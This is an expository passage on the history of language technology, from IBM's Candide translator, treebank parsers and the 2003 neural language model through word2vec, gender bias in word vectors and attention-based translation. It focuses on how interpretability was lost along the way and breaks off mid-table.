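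Candide also helped human translators work faster. In 1993, translators using a tool that displayed Candide's draft beside the French took on average 62.5% of the time they needed unaided.

By then Candide contained a good deal of linguistics, so the comparison was not a clean test of statistics against rules. At first the program had to learn "speaks" and "parle" separately from "speak" and "parlent". The group therefore added a stage that replaced each verb with its infinitive and a tense marker, and Mercer prepared tables of 12,000 French verbs. Handwritten rules translated names and numbers, and others rearranged the English into an order closer to French. For example, "my aunt's pen" became roughly "pen 's my aunt", to match "le stylo de ma tante".

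Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher who favoured symbolic methods, pointed to these additions in *Corpora and Machine Translation* (Wilks, 1993) and *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994). He compared Candide to the soup in the folk tale, which gets its flavour from everything except the stone. He argued that pure statistics had stalled at translating about 40% of sentences correctly, and that the progress since then came from linguistics.

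Candide's improvement between 1992 and 1993 is consistent with this, but the group was also refining its statistical models in those years, and the published scores don't separate the two effects. Wilks thought that sequences longer than three words would remain computationally impractical, but by 2013 Google was using five-word sequences, as Brown and Mercer learned at the workshop where they spoke.

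Wilks's sentence "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" was a harder case for Candide. To translate "several" into a language with grammatical gender, a translator has to decide whether it refers to the soldiers or the women, which requires knowing that people who are shot at tend to fall. Wilks accepted that a large enough corpus might contain statistical traces even of this knowledge, but doubted that anyone could gather enough text.

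Brown and Mercer deny that they opposed linguistics and say that they "just didn't know any". The group's reputation for hostility to linguistics owes much to a remark attributed to Jelinek about speech recognition, not translation. *very sad news* (2010), a blog post on his death, gives the popular version, that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. It adds that Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a milder version in which the linguist leaves, and that Jelinek more or less denied the story in his 2009 speech. Other accounts trace the remark to a 1988 workshop. In 2004 Jelinek gave a lecture called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", partly to correct the impression that he disliked them.

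The published text of the 2009 speech contains neither the remark nor a denial of it. Jelinek writes that IBM's management lent his group three linguists, who later went back to their old department. One of them had promised to "just make a little grammar" for the recogniser and never did. By this account the linguists weren't fired, and it is unclear whether he ever made the joke in its famous form.

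### What an inspector could read

The translation model was a set of tables that a person could read. In one early experiment, Brown and colleagues estimated 81 million parameters from 40,000 sentence pairs, starting with no information about which words matched. Three of the entries looked like this:

| English word | Likeliest French words | Likeliest fertilities |
|---|---|---|
| the | le (.610), la (.178), l' (.083) | 1 (.871) |
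| not | pas (.469), ne (.460) | 2 (.758) |
| hear | bravo (.992), entendre (.005) | 0 (.584), 1 (.416) |

The entries for "the" and "not" match a dictionary, including the two words French usually needs for "not". The odd number in the entry for "hear" comes from the parliamentary source text, in which English-speaking members show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!". The fertilities fit this explanation, because one "hear" produces "bravo" and the other produces nothing. Someone inspecting the table can find the cause of the odd number and predict that a system using the table will have trouble with ordinary sentences about hearing.

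The group could also examine a single translation by listing its alignment, looking up each factor and comparing the product with that of a rival translation. If a correct human translation had a higher product than Candide's own, the search had missed it. If it had a lower one, the models were at fault. Berger and colleagues found that only 5% of the errors came from the search, so they put most of their effort into the models. The group also found design faults by reading the alignments. The 1990 model could not have two English words jointly produce one French word, so it derived "aller" from "go" alone and nothing from "to".

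Wilks overstated the problem when he complained that a sentence either translates or doesn't "and you cannot ask why". One could ask which factor had decided the matter, but the answer would be a number that summed up thousands of sentences, whereas SHRDLU could give a goal as its reason. Candide also had no rule to correct, and Wilks noted that the purely statistical remedy for an error was more data. The 1994 system was harder to follow than the early one. It listed 140 candidate sentences using simpler models, then altered them word by word and re-ranked them with more complicated models.

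Still, the numbers in Candide's tables were in one respect better founded than some of SHRDLU's. Winograd had used his own judgement to choose the 200-point bonus for interpreting "it", while the .992 for "bravo" came from the parliamentary record, where anyone could check it. Each parameter in the tables could also be explained in a sentence, for example as the chance that "hear" produces "bravo".

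## Treebank parsers, grammar with learned probabilities

SHRDLU's grammar had no statistics on which readings of a sentence were common. In the 1990s, researchers combined grammar with statistics, which Candide's main models had used without a grammar. They kept the rules that build parse trees and estimated each rule's probability from sentences that people had parsed by hand. Programs that work this way are called statistical parsers, and many language systems relied on them for about two decades.

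### How fast the trees multiply

Rule-based parsers needed probabilities because ordinary sentences have far more trees than people notice. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, begin with "Put the block in the box on the table", which has two. Either the block is already in the box and should go on the table, or the box is on the table and the block should go into it. Adding "in the kitchen" makes five trees, and a fourth prepositional phrase makes fourteen. The totals are the Catalan numbers, a series that counts the ways to group a row of items in pairs:

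| Prepositional phrases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse trees | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 132 | 429 | 1,430 | 4,862 |

With n phrases, the number of trees is C(2n, n) − C(2n, n−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a things. For three phrases, that is 20 − 15 = 5. Church and Patil's parser produced exactly these totals for sentences with up to nine phrases, such as "It was the number of products of products".

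Words that can be two parts of speech add still more trees. In one of their examples, the parser found seven trees, five with "total" as a noun and two with it as a verb. Adding one more prepositional phrase raised the number of trees to 19.

Church and Patil proposed that a parser look up the whole set of such trees in a table, by the number of phrases, instead of listing them one by one. This saves time but doesn't choose between the trees. SHRDLU could choose by checking whether there was a block in the box, but a program that reads a newspaper has no such scene to check, so it needs another way to rank the trees.

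### A treebank made by hand

A treebank is a collection of sentences with their parse trees. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes the first three years of the most influential one, the Penn Treebank. By the end of that period, it had over 4.5 million words of American English labelled with parts of speech, and about 2.9 million of them also had parse trees. Roughly a million of the parsed words came from Dow Jones news stories. The rest included scientific abstracts, computer manuals and passages from Mark Twain and Herman Melville.

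A rule-based parser called Fidditch first built the pieces of each tree that it could determine with confidence, and the annotators joined these with a mouse. Fidditch left nearly all prepositional phrases unattached, except those beginning with "of", because placing them usually takes knowledge from outside the grammar. The treebank therefore recorded human decisions about these attachments, which grammars had failed to resolve.

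After three or four months of practice, annotators worked at speeds from about 750 to well over 1,000 words an hour. For most of the material, one person corrected each sentence once. Annotators later proofread about a million words at 4,000 words an hour, slowly enough to catch gross errors but too fast to check every attachment. Some attachments had no single right answer. In "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago", "blown ashore" can describe either the boatload or the warriors, and it makes no difference which. The annotators had a special notation for such cases.

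### Probabilities for grammar rules

The simplest statistical parser uses a probabilistic context-free grammar. A context-free grammar, as Momen (2024) explains in *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models*, consists of rules that break a category such as "noun phrase" into smaller categories or words. "Context-free" means that a rule applies in the same way wherever its category occurs. The probabilistic version gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one category add up to one. A treebank supplies the numbers:

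P(A → B C) = count(A → B C) / count(A)

For example, if a treebank has 1,000 noun phrases and 200 of them consist of a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, the rule for that combination gets a probability of 0.2. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, counting a rule each time it occurs. The parser chooses the most probable tree. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees, so the grammar is also a language model.

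Take "She saw the man with the telescope", with invented probabilities. The last two columns show how often each tree uses each rule.

| Rule | Probability | She has the telescope | The man has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| noun phrase → pronoun | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| noun phrase → article + noun | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| noun phrase → noun phrase + prepositional phrase | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
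| verb phrase → verb + noun phrase | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| verb phrase → verb phrase + prepositional phrase | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The rules that turn categories into words, such as noun → "telescope", contribute the same factor to both trees, so they can be left out. The products are:

- She has the telescope: 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.01575
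- The man has it: 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.0105

The parser selects the reading in which she has the telescope, which has a probability of 0.01575 / (0.01575 + 0.0105), or 60%. Every other factor cancels, so the choice depends only on 0.3 being larger than 0.2.

This makes the decision easy to explain, but it also reveals a flaw in the grammar. The words have no influence on where the phrase goes, so the grammar would make the same choice for "She saw the man with the beard". In the course slides *Statistical Learning of Natural Language*, Sarkar contrasts "I bought the shirt with pockets" with "I washed the shirt with soap". The two sentences have the same sequence of categories, and only the words show that the pockets belong to the shirt and the soap to the washing.

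In the late 1990s, Michael Collins and Eugene Charniak each built parsers that labelled every phrase with its head, or main word, and made the probabilities depend on these heads. A parser could then learn that "washed" often takes a phrase beginning with "with". Using specific words led to the same sparse-data problem that IBM's group had met with trigrams, so these parsers also needed smoothing, which they did by mixing the counts for specific words with counts for broader categories.

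### Accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal*

Researchers compared parsers on a fixed set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank. The score counts phrases. A phrase is correct if it has the same label, the same first word and the same last word as one in the annotators' tree. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the annotators' phrases that the parser found, and the F1 score combines them:

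F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two trees for the telescope sentence each have seven phrases and share six of them. A parser that chose the wrong tree would score 6/7, or about 86%, despite having the wrong person hold the telescope. In a longer sentence, the same mistake would lower the score even less.

A plain probabilistic grammar taken straight from the treebank scores in the low seventies. Collins's parser of 1997 reached about 88, and Charniak's of 2000 nearly 90. Some of this improvement was possible without probabilities for individual words. In 2003 Dan Klein and Christopher Manning reached about 86 without them by dividing the grammar's categories more finely, for example by treating a noun phrase differently depending on the phrase above it. Their grammar was smaller and easier to interpret than the word-based parsers, and scored only a few points below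 the best of them.

Neural networks then took over the scoring, and in one case the whole task. *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (Vinyals et al., 2015) treated parsing as translation. Its network read a sentence and wrote out the tree as a string of brackets and labels, one symbol at a time. The network had a general-purpose design for turning one sequence into another and contained no grammar. A single network trained only on the treebank scored 88.3, about as well as Collins's parser. The best version, which combined several networks and used extra data, scored 92.8.

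The parser in Kitaev and Klein's *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (2018) still produces a tree but uses no grammar rules. Its transformer network scores every stretch of words under every possible label, such as "the man" as a noun phrase. A tree's score is the sum of its phrases' scores, and a search procedure finds the highest-scoring tree. Training pushes the score of the annotators' tree above that of every other tree, by a margin that grows with the number of wrong phrases in the other tree.

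| Parser | Year | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | 1997 | about 88 |
| Charniak | 2000 | about 89.5 |
| Vinyals and colleagues, one network, treebank only | 2015 | 88.3 |
| Vinyals and colleagues, several networks and extra data | 2015 | 92.8 |
| Kitaev and Klein, treebank only | 2018 | 93.55 |
| Kitaev and Klein, with pretrained word representations | 2018 | 95.13 |

The pretrained representations came from ELMo, a language model trained on plain text without any trees. Its training to predict words evidently produced representations useful for parsing.

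### Why applications dropped the parser

In most applications the parser was one stage of a pipeline, because few users wanted a parse tree for its own sake. A tagger labelled the parts of speech, the parser built a tree from them, another program used the tree to work out who did what to whom, and a final program answered the question or filled in the database. Each stage used the previous stage's output without checking it. If three stages each handle 90% of sentences correctly, and no stage repairs an earlier mistake, only about 73% of sentences come out correct.

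Kitaev and Klein's parser improved slightly when they removed a separate tagging stage. It first used part-of-speech tags from another program and scored 93.15 on the sentences they used for development. When they replaced the tags and word vectors with a network that processed each word letter by letter, the score rose to 93.61.

Building a treebank can also take a team of linguists and students months or years, Momen notes, and a parser trained on one kind of text does worse on another. Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, tested a ready-made parser, trained on web text, on *Wall Street Journal* sentences. It linked 84.2% of words to the right head, compared with 92.7% for a parser trained on the same kind of news.

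The decisive change came around 2018 with networks such as BERT, which learn by predicting missing words in large amounts of plain text. Developers could then adapt one of these networks directly to a task, without a parser. Giving the network parse trees as well was worthwhile only if they contained information it had not already learned.

### Giving trees to pretrained networks

Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, tested this by adding a step to the training. They took BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network trained on more text, and trained each to produce dependency trees from an English treebank. Both became good parsers. They then trained the networks on the tasks themselves and compared them with copies that had skipped the trees. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

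| Task | BERT | BERT after parsing | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.1 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| The same, with trick examples | 53.3 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 92.4 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Questions about social situations | 60.7 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |

The largest gain was BERT's 3.4 points on the trick examples, which catch systems that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same test. The results may have been poor because learning to parse overwrote something useful, so Glavaš and Vulić repeated the experiment. This time they froze the original weights during the parsing step and trained only a small set of added weights, but they again found no significant gain.

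Training on treebanks raised scores more in other languages, but much of the gain came from the extra text rather than the trees. On a Turkish test with two possible answers per question, a multilingual version of BERT scored 52.0% before training on a Turkish treebank and 57.4% after. When Glavaš and Vulić instead trained it to predict missing words in the same sentences, without the trees, it reached 56.4%, so the extra text accounted for most of the gain. On a similar Chinese test, plain text accounted for about half of a 4.2-point gain, so the trees may have contributed something there.

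Sachan and colleagues gave BERT the trees as an extra input. They mainly tested it on semantic role labelling, which means finding who did what to whom in a sentence. BERT alone had an F1 score of 87.5. Trees made by human annotators raised this to 91.0, a large gain. Trees from the parser that was 92.7% accurate did not improve the score, which stayed between 87.4 and 87.5. Even the human trees made no difference on another task, finding the names of people, places and organisations.

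So the trees did contain information that BERT lacked, but they helped only when they were almost free of errors, and applications don't have human annotators to parse their input. The gain from human trees may also be somewhat inflated. The test's role labels follow PropBank, whose annotators marked roles on the phrases of the Penn Treebank, so a correct tree already shows where many of the answers begin and end.

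Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), however, reported in *Syntax-BERT* that syntax trees consistently improved several pretrained networks. Kulmizev and Nivre also warn against concluding too much from failures, since the result may depend on the type of tree and how researchers feed it into the network. They cite a study in which graphs of meaning relations helped slightly more than syntactic trees did. A network may also gain nothing from trees because it has already learned the grammar, and researchers have recovered approximate trees from BERT's activations.

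Trees are most likely to remain useful where text is scarce. Glavaš and Vulić expect them to help in languages without enough text for large-scale pretraining, and the gains in their experiments were larger for Turkish and Chinese than for French and German. Structure can also help without a treebank. In *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, Shen (2022) built a transformer-like network that must link words into a dependency graph while it learns from plain text. Its graphs came close to those of human annotators, and it outperformed a standard transformer on several tasks.

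### Finding the error in a tree

Suppose a system reports that the man had the telescope when she had it. In a pipeline with a plain probabilistic grammar, an engineer can print the tree and check whether the prepositional phrase is attached to "the man". If it isn't, the tree is right and the fault lies in a later stage. If it is, the engineer can compare the products of the rule probabilities for the two possible trees, find the rule that made the wrong one score higher, and look up the treebank sentences behind that rule's probability. Some of those sentences may have attachments that nobody checked.

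This became harder as parsers improved. Collins's and Charniak's parsers combined many smoothed probabilities for particular words in each decision, although these were still calculated from counts. Kitaev and Klein's parser also produces a tree, and an engineer can list the score of every phrase in it, but the scores come from eight layers of attention. Kitaev and Klein had to run experiments to learn what the network relied on. When they stopped a trained parser from using word positions to direct its attention, its score fell from 93.15 to 72.45. When they stopped it from using word content to direct its attention, its score fell only to 90.84. These results describe the parser's general behavior but don't explain why it attached a particular phrase to a particular noun.

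A system that goes directly from text to answer produces no parse tree, so an engineer can't tell from a wrong answer whether the network misread the grammar or made a mistake later. Adding a tree back doesn't guarantee an explanation. Sachan and colleagues found signs that a network trained with error-prone trees learns to rely on them less. An engineer could then find that the tree is right and the answer wrong, or the reverse, and learn little about how the network reached the answer.

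## The neural language model of 2003, words as learned vectors

Candide and the early statistical parsers stored what they had learned in tables, where each number belonged to a particular word pair, word sequence or grammar rule. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network that represents each word as a vector. Manning dates the first neural language model to the conference version of this work, from 2000. Like this network, large language models start by looking up a vector for each token and finish with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities.

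### Why counts don't carry over to similar words

Suppose a model's training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", and the model later has to predict "A dog was running in a room". The first sentence ought to help with the second, because "dog" is used much like "cat" and "room" much like "bedroom". But the two sentences share only the word "in". A trigram model trained on the first sentence raises its counts for "the cat is", "cat is walking" and so on, none of which occurs in the second. Smoothing doesn't solve this, because it ignores the similarity between "cat" and "dog".

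Word classes, like the hidden ones in Pereira's model, partly solve the problem because a model can put "cat" and "dog" in the same class. Vectors are more flexible because two words can be close in some respects and far apart in others. If the network gives similar vectors to the two words in each of the pairs "cat" and "dog", "the" and "a", "is" and "was", "walking" and "running", and "bedroom" and "room", then six words in the sentence about the cat can each be swapped for a similar one. These swaps produce 64 sentences, counting the original, and seeing any one of them in training raises the probability of the others.

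### From five words to a probability

The network that Bengio and colleagues trained on Associated Press (AP) news had a vocabulary of 17,964 words. It predicted each word from the five before it:

1. **Look-up.** A table C holds a vector of 100 numbers for every word in the vocabulary. The network looks up the vectors of the five preceding words.
2. **Joining.** It puts the five vectors end to end, which gives a list of 500 numbers, x. The position in the list preserves the word order.
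3. **Hidden layer.** Each of 60 units computes a weighted sum of the 500 numbers, adds a constant and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.
4. **Scores.** Every word in the vocabulary gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the 60 results plus a second weighted sum taken directly from x.
5. **Softmax.** The network converts the 17,964 scores into probabilities.

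In symbols, with n − 1 preceding words:

x = (C(wₜ₋₁), C(wₜ₋₂), …, C(wₜ₋ₙ₊₁))

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

P(wₜ = i | preceding words) = e^(yᵢ) / (sum over all words j of e^(yⱼ))

H, U and W are tables of weights, b and d are lists of constants, and yᵢ is the score of word i. The hidden layer lets a score depend on combinations of the preceding words; without it, each word would add its own fixed amount.

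Training uses gradient descent to adjust the word vectors along with the network's other weights. Because "cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, training tends to push their vectors in similar directions. Bengio and colleagues also tried fixed vectors calculated beforehand from counts of neighbouring words, but without success.

The AP network has about 11.9 million weights. A sixth word of context would add about 1.8 million more, but it would multiply the size of a full table of word sequences by 17,964.

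### A softmax worked by hand

A toy version with two-dimensional vectors shows how learning carries over from one word to another. It has no hidden layer and uses only the previous word to predict which of three words comes next. The weights are (1, 0) for "is", (0, 1) for "bedroom" and (0.5, 0) for "in". The vector for "cat" is (2, 0).

Each score is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. After "cat", "is" scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, "bedroom" scores 0 and "in" scores 1. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

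Suppose the training text contains "cat is". Gradient descent raises the weights for "is" and lowers the others, each by the step size × the error in the probability × the vector for "cat". With a step size of 0.1, the weights for "is" rise from (1, 0) to about (1.07, 0). This example keeps the word vectors fixed to shorten the arithmetic.

| Previous word | Vector | P(is) before | P(is) after |
|---|---|---|---|
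| cat | (2, 0) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| dog | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| the | (0, 2) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The model now assigns a higher probability to "is" after "dog", although "dog" did not appear in this training step. In a table of counts, only the entry for "cat is" would have changed.

### Lower perplexity, at a price

Bengio and colleagues compared their networks with the best n-gram models of the time on two collections of text. The Brown corpus is a mixture of American English texts, and the AP corpus consists of news from 1995 and 1996. The table gives perplexity on text outside the training set:

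| Corpus | Training words | Smoothed trigram | Best n-gram model | Network averaged with trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 800,000 | 336 | 312 | 252 |
| AP news | about 14 million | 132 | 117 | 109 |

When the network's probabilities were averaged with those of a trigram model, its perplexity was 19% lower than the best n-gram model's on Brown, but only 7% lower on the larger AP corpus. Averaging helped because the two models made different mistakes. Without the trigram model, the same Brown network had a perplexity of 276, still well below the best n-gram model's 312. Longer contexts also helped the network. On Brown, one version improved from 293 to 279 when it used four preceding words instead of two, while the best type of n-gram model stayed at 312.

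Training the network for only five passes through the AP corpus took about three weeks on 40 processors. An n-gram model can look up the probability of a single word, but softmax requires a score for every word in the vocabulary. Computing these scores took up 99.7% of the arithmetic.

Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, tested how much of the design's weakness was due to the computers and training methods of 2003. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the original network had a perplexity of 216. Making it much larger reduced this only to 128. A rebuilt version with 16 layers, modern training methods and a rough summary of the more distant text reached 31.7, compared with 25.0 for a transformer of the same size. But the rebuilt network still made poor use of distant words. On a test where the missing word can be guessed only from a long passage,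 it was right less than 1% of the time, while the transformer was right 31% of the time.

### Recurrent networks and word2vec

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) removed the fixed window in *Recurrent neural network based language model*. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its hidden layer's results back in with the next word, so traces of earlier words can persist. On recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text, a speech recogniser with an n-gram model got 13.5% of words wrong. Adding three recurrent networks trained on the same text reduced this to 11.1%, and perplexity fell from 221 to 121. These networks kept learning during the test, and without that the error rate was 11.3%.

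The gain was smaller against a stronger system. On recorded meetings, recurrent networks trained on 5.4 million words reduced the error rate from 24.1% to 22.8% when added to an n-gram model built from more than a billion words. Training was also faster, with the basic recurrent network taking about six hours on the Brown corpus, compared with a reported 113 days for a basic version of the 2003 design on similar data.

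In 2013 a group at Google made word vectors fast enough to compute that almost anyone could use them. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) removed the hidden layer in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* because they wanted good vectors rather than good predictions of the next word. Their method, word2vec, has two versions. One predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from a single word. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) then introduced negative sampling in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. It avoids scoring the whole vocabulary by training the model to distinguish a word's real neighbours from a few random words.

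Word2vec could learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. In a larger test on 6 billion words of Google News, skip-gram took two and a half days on about 125 processor cores to learn vectors of 1,000 numbers. The older design took 14 days on about 180 cores for vectors of only 100 numbers.

The group tested the vectors with analogies. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", the program computes biggest − big + small and finds the word with the nearest vector, which should be "smallest". The most famous example is king − man + woman, which leads to "queen". Skip-gram's vectors gave the right word for 65.6% of nearly 20,000 such questions, compared with 50.8% for the older design's.

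### Where readability was lost

Candide's table had a single entry, .992, for the relationship between "hear" and "bravo". The 2003 network has no such entry. In the AP version, one candidate word's score depends on about 31,000 weights. Its probability depends on about 10 million of the network's 11.9 million weights, because softmax divides by a total that includes every other candidate's score. Nearly all of those weights also contribute to every other prediction the network makes, so an engineer can't correct one word pair by changing one number.

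Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) had described the cause of this years earlier in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each unit of a network stands for one thing, while in a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. Suppose a network with distributed representations learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections from the chimpanzee pattern, so if the gorilla pattern is similar, the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. But each connection now helps to store many facts, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where any one of them is stored. The sharing that lets the network generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas, or from "cat" to "dog", therefore also makes it hard to interpret.

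Sharing alone doesn't make a system unreadable. *Lecture 7*, from Grosse's university course notes, gives a small distributed representation with named columns, such as "plural", "person" and "building". "Students" and "colleges" are both marked as plural, and a second table shows that plural words make "are" more likely to come next. The example is easy to follow because a person chose and labelled the columns, whereas the columns in the 2003 network were produced by training and have no labels.

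The columns need not correspond to anything a person would name, either. In the toy model, rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees changes "cat" from (2, 0) to about (1.41, 1.41). If the weights for the next words rotate by the same angle, every score and probability stays the same. The same is true of the word vectors in the full network if the weights applied to them rotate to match. Nothing in the prediction task therefore favors lining up "plural" or "animal" with one particular column. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly notes that positive words may have similar vectors, but a single dimension is unlikely to stand for positivity.

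*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) looks for rotations that make the columns easier to interpret without affecting the quality of the model. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) identifies interpretable axes with independent component analysis, a statistical method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. These methods make the word vectors easier to interpret, but they don't explain what the hidden layer does with them. Bengio and colleagues left even the interpretation of the vectors to future work, and suggested starting with vectors of two numbers, which are easy to plot.

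### Gender associations in word vectors

Nobody chose what the vectors contain, so they could contain things nobody had noticed. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, none of the hundreds or thousands of papers already written on word vectors had recognised how sexist the vectors were.

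In their simplest test, they subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured how far each occupation lay in that direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. The ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, where 1 is perfect agreement. It had a correlation of 0.81 with a ranking from vectors that another method had learned from web pages, so the pattern was not peculiar to word2vec or to the news.

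"Male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse", because people tend to mention what is unusual. Yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", because training draws on all the contexts in which the words occur. Someone checking a table of word-pair counts could easily have missed this association.

The paper became best known for its analogies. Besides the one in its title, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he" and had ten crowd workers judge each pair. At least half the workers rated 29 pairs as stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 as appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

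Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that such analogies are poor evidence. The standard program excludes the words in the question from its answers. If someone asks what relates to "woman" as "doctor" relates to "man", it can't answer "doctor", even if that vector is the closest. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the program did answer "doctor", and it answered "computer programmer" where it had previously answered "homemaker". Accuracy on the general analogy test also fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question, such as answering "king" when asked what relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man".

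Vocabulary size also affected the results. With the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate pairs, the answer to the doctor question was "midwife" with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which did not include "gynecologist", and "gynecologist" with a vocabulary of 100,000.

These criticisms don't affect the occupation ranking, which involves no search for an answer and no banned words. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases and object only to using analogies to measure them.

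Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They identified a gender direction from ten word pairs and subtracted it from words that should be neutral, so that "nurse" ended up equally far from "he" and "she". In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that this mostly hid the bias. Words with the same stereotype, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", were still close together, and a simple classifier could still predict which words had leaned male or female before the correction.

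## Google Translate's change to a neural network in 2016

In 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system behind Google Translate with a neural network. The old system descended from Candide, and engineers could examine its parts one at a time. The new system came much closer to the quality of human translators in Google's tests, but it used a single network to produce translations, so engineers could no longer trace a word choice to an entry in a table.

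### The phrase table

Candide's models translated word by word. Later statistical systems translated phrases, meaning short runs of words of any kind, so that a word's neighbours could help to settle its meaning. Their central component was a phrase table, which a program compiled from a large bilingual text. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", so a table might contain these entries, with invented probabilities:

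| French phrase | English phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| l'avocat | the lawyer | 0.90 |
| l'avocat | the avocado | 0.08 |
| un avocat mûr | a ripe avocado | 0.95 |

To translate a sentence, the system divided it into phrases, looked them up and searched for the combination and order with the highest score:

score = λ₁ × log(phrase probabilities) + λ₂ × log(language-model probability) + λ₃ × reordering score + λ₄ × length

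Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first two terms work much like Candide's translation model and language model. The other two terms penalize unlikely changes of word order and translations of the wrong length. Engineers built the components separately, then tuned the weights λ on a small set of translated sentences.

If the system translated "éplucher l'avocat" as "peel the lawyer" instead of "peel the avocado", an engineer could list the phrases it had used, compare their scores with those of the right translation, and see which component had made the wrong one score higher. Adding an entry for the whole phrase to the table might fix the problem. The table had millions of entries for a major language, too many for anyone to read, but a person could still read and change a single entry.

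### Encoder, decoder and attention

The replacement grew out of two papers from 2014. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, joined two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word and turns it into one vector of a fixed size. The decoder is a language model that also receives this vector. It predicts the first word of the translation, then the second word given the first, and continues until it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. For a source sentence x and a translation y, the probability is:

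P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

This is the chain rule with the source sentence as an added condition. Candide had one model for matching the French and another for good English. Here a single network does both jobs, so an engineer can't trace a wrong word to one of two separate models.

On English-to-French news, the network had a BLEU score of 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

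Networks that encoded a sentence as a single vector translated long sentences less well, because the vector had to hold a sentence of any length. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives an example in which a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". A network of this type translated the beginning well, but by the end its translation said that the doctor acted according to his state of health.

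Their remedy was to keep a separate vector for every source word and give the decoder a different mixture of these vectors at each step. This is attention, and it works as follows:

1. One recurrent network reads the source sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. Joining their results gives each word a vector h that also carries information about the words around it.
2. Before each output word, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each source vector and gives it a score.
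3. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. The decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors, and uses it to predict the next word.

Take the French sentence "Il la voit" ("He sees her"), with invented scores. For the output word "sees", the scores for "Il", "la" and "voit" are 1, 0 and 3. Raising e to each score gives 2.72, 1 and 20.09, a total of 23.80. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The other two output words work the same way:

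| Output word | Scores (Il, la, voit) | Weight on "Il" | Weight on "la" | Weight on "voit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 3, 0, 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
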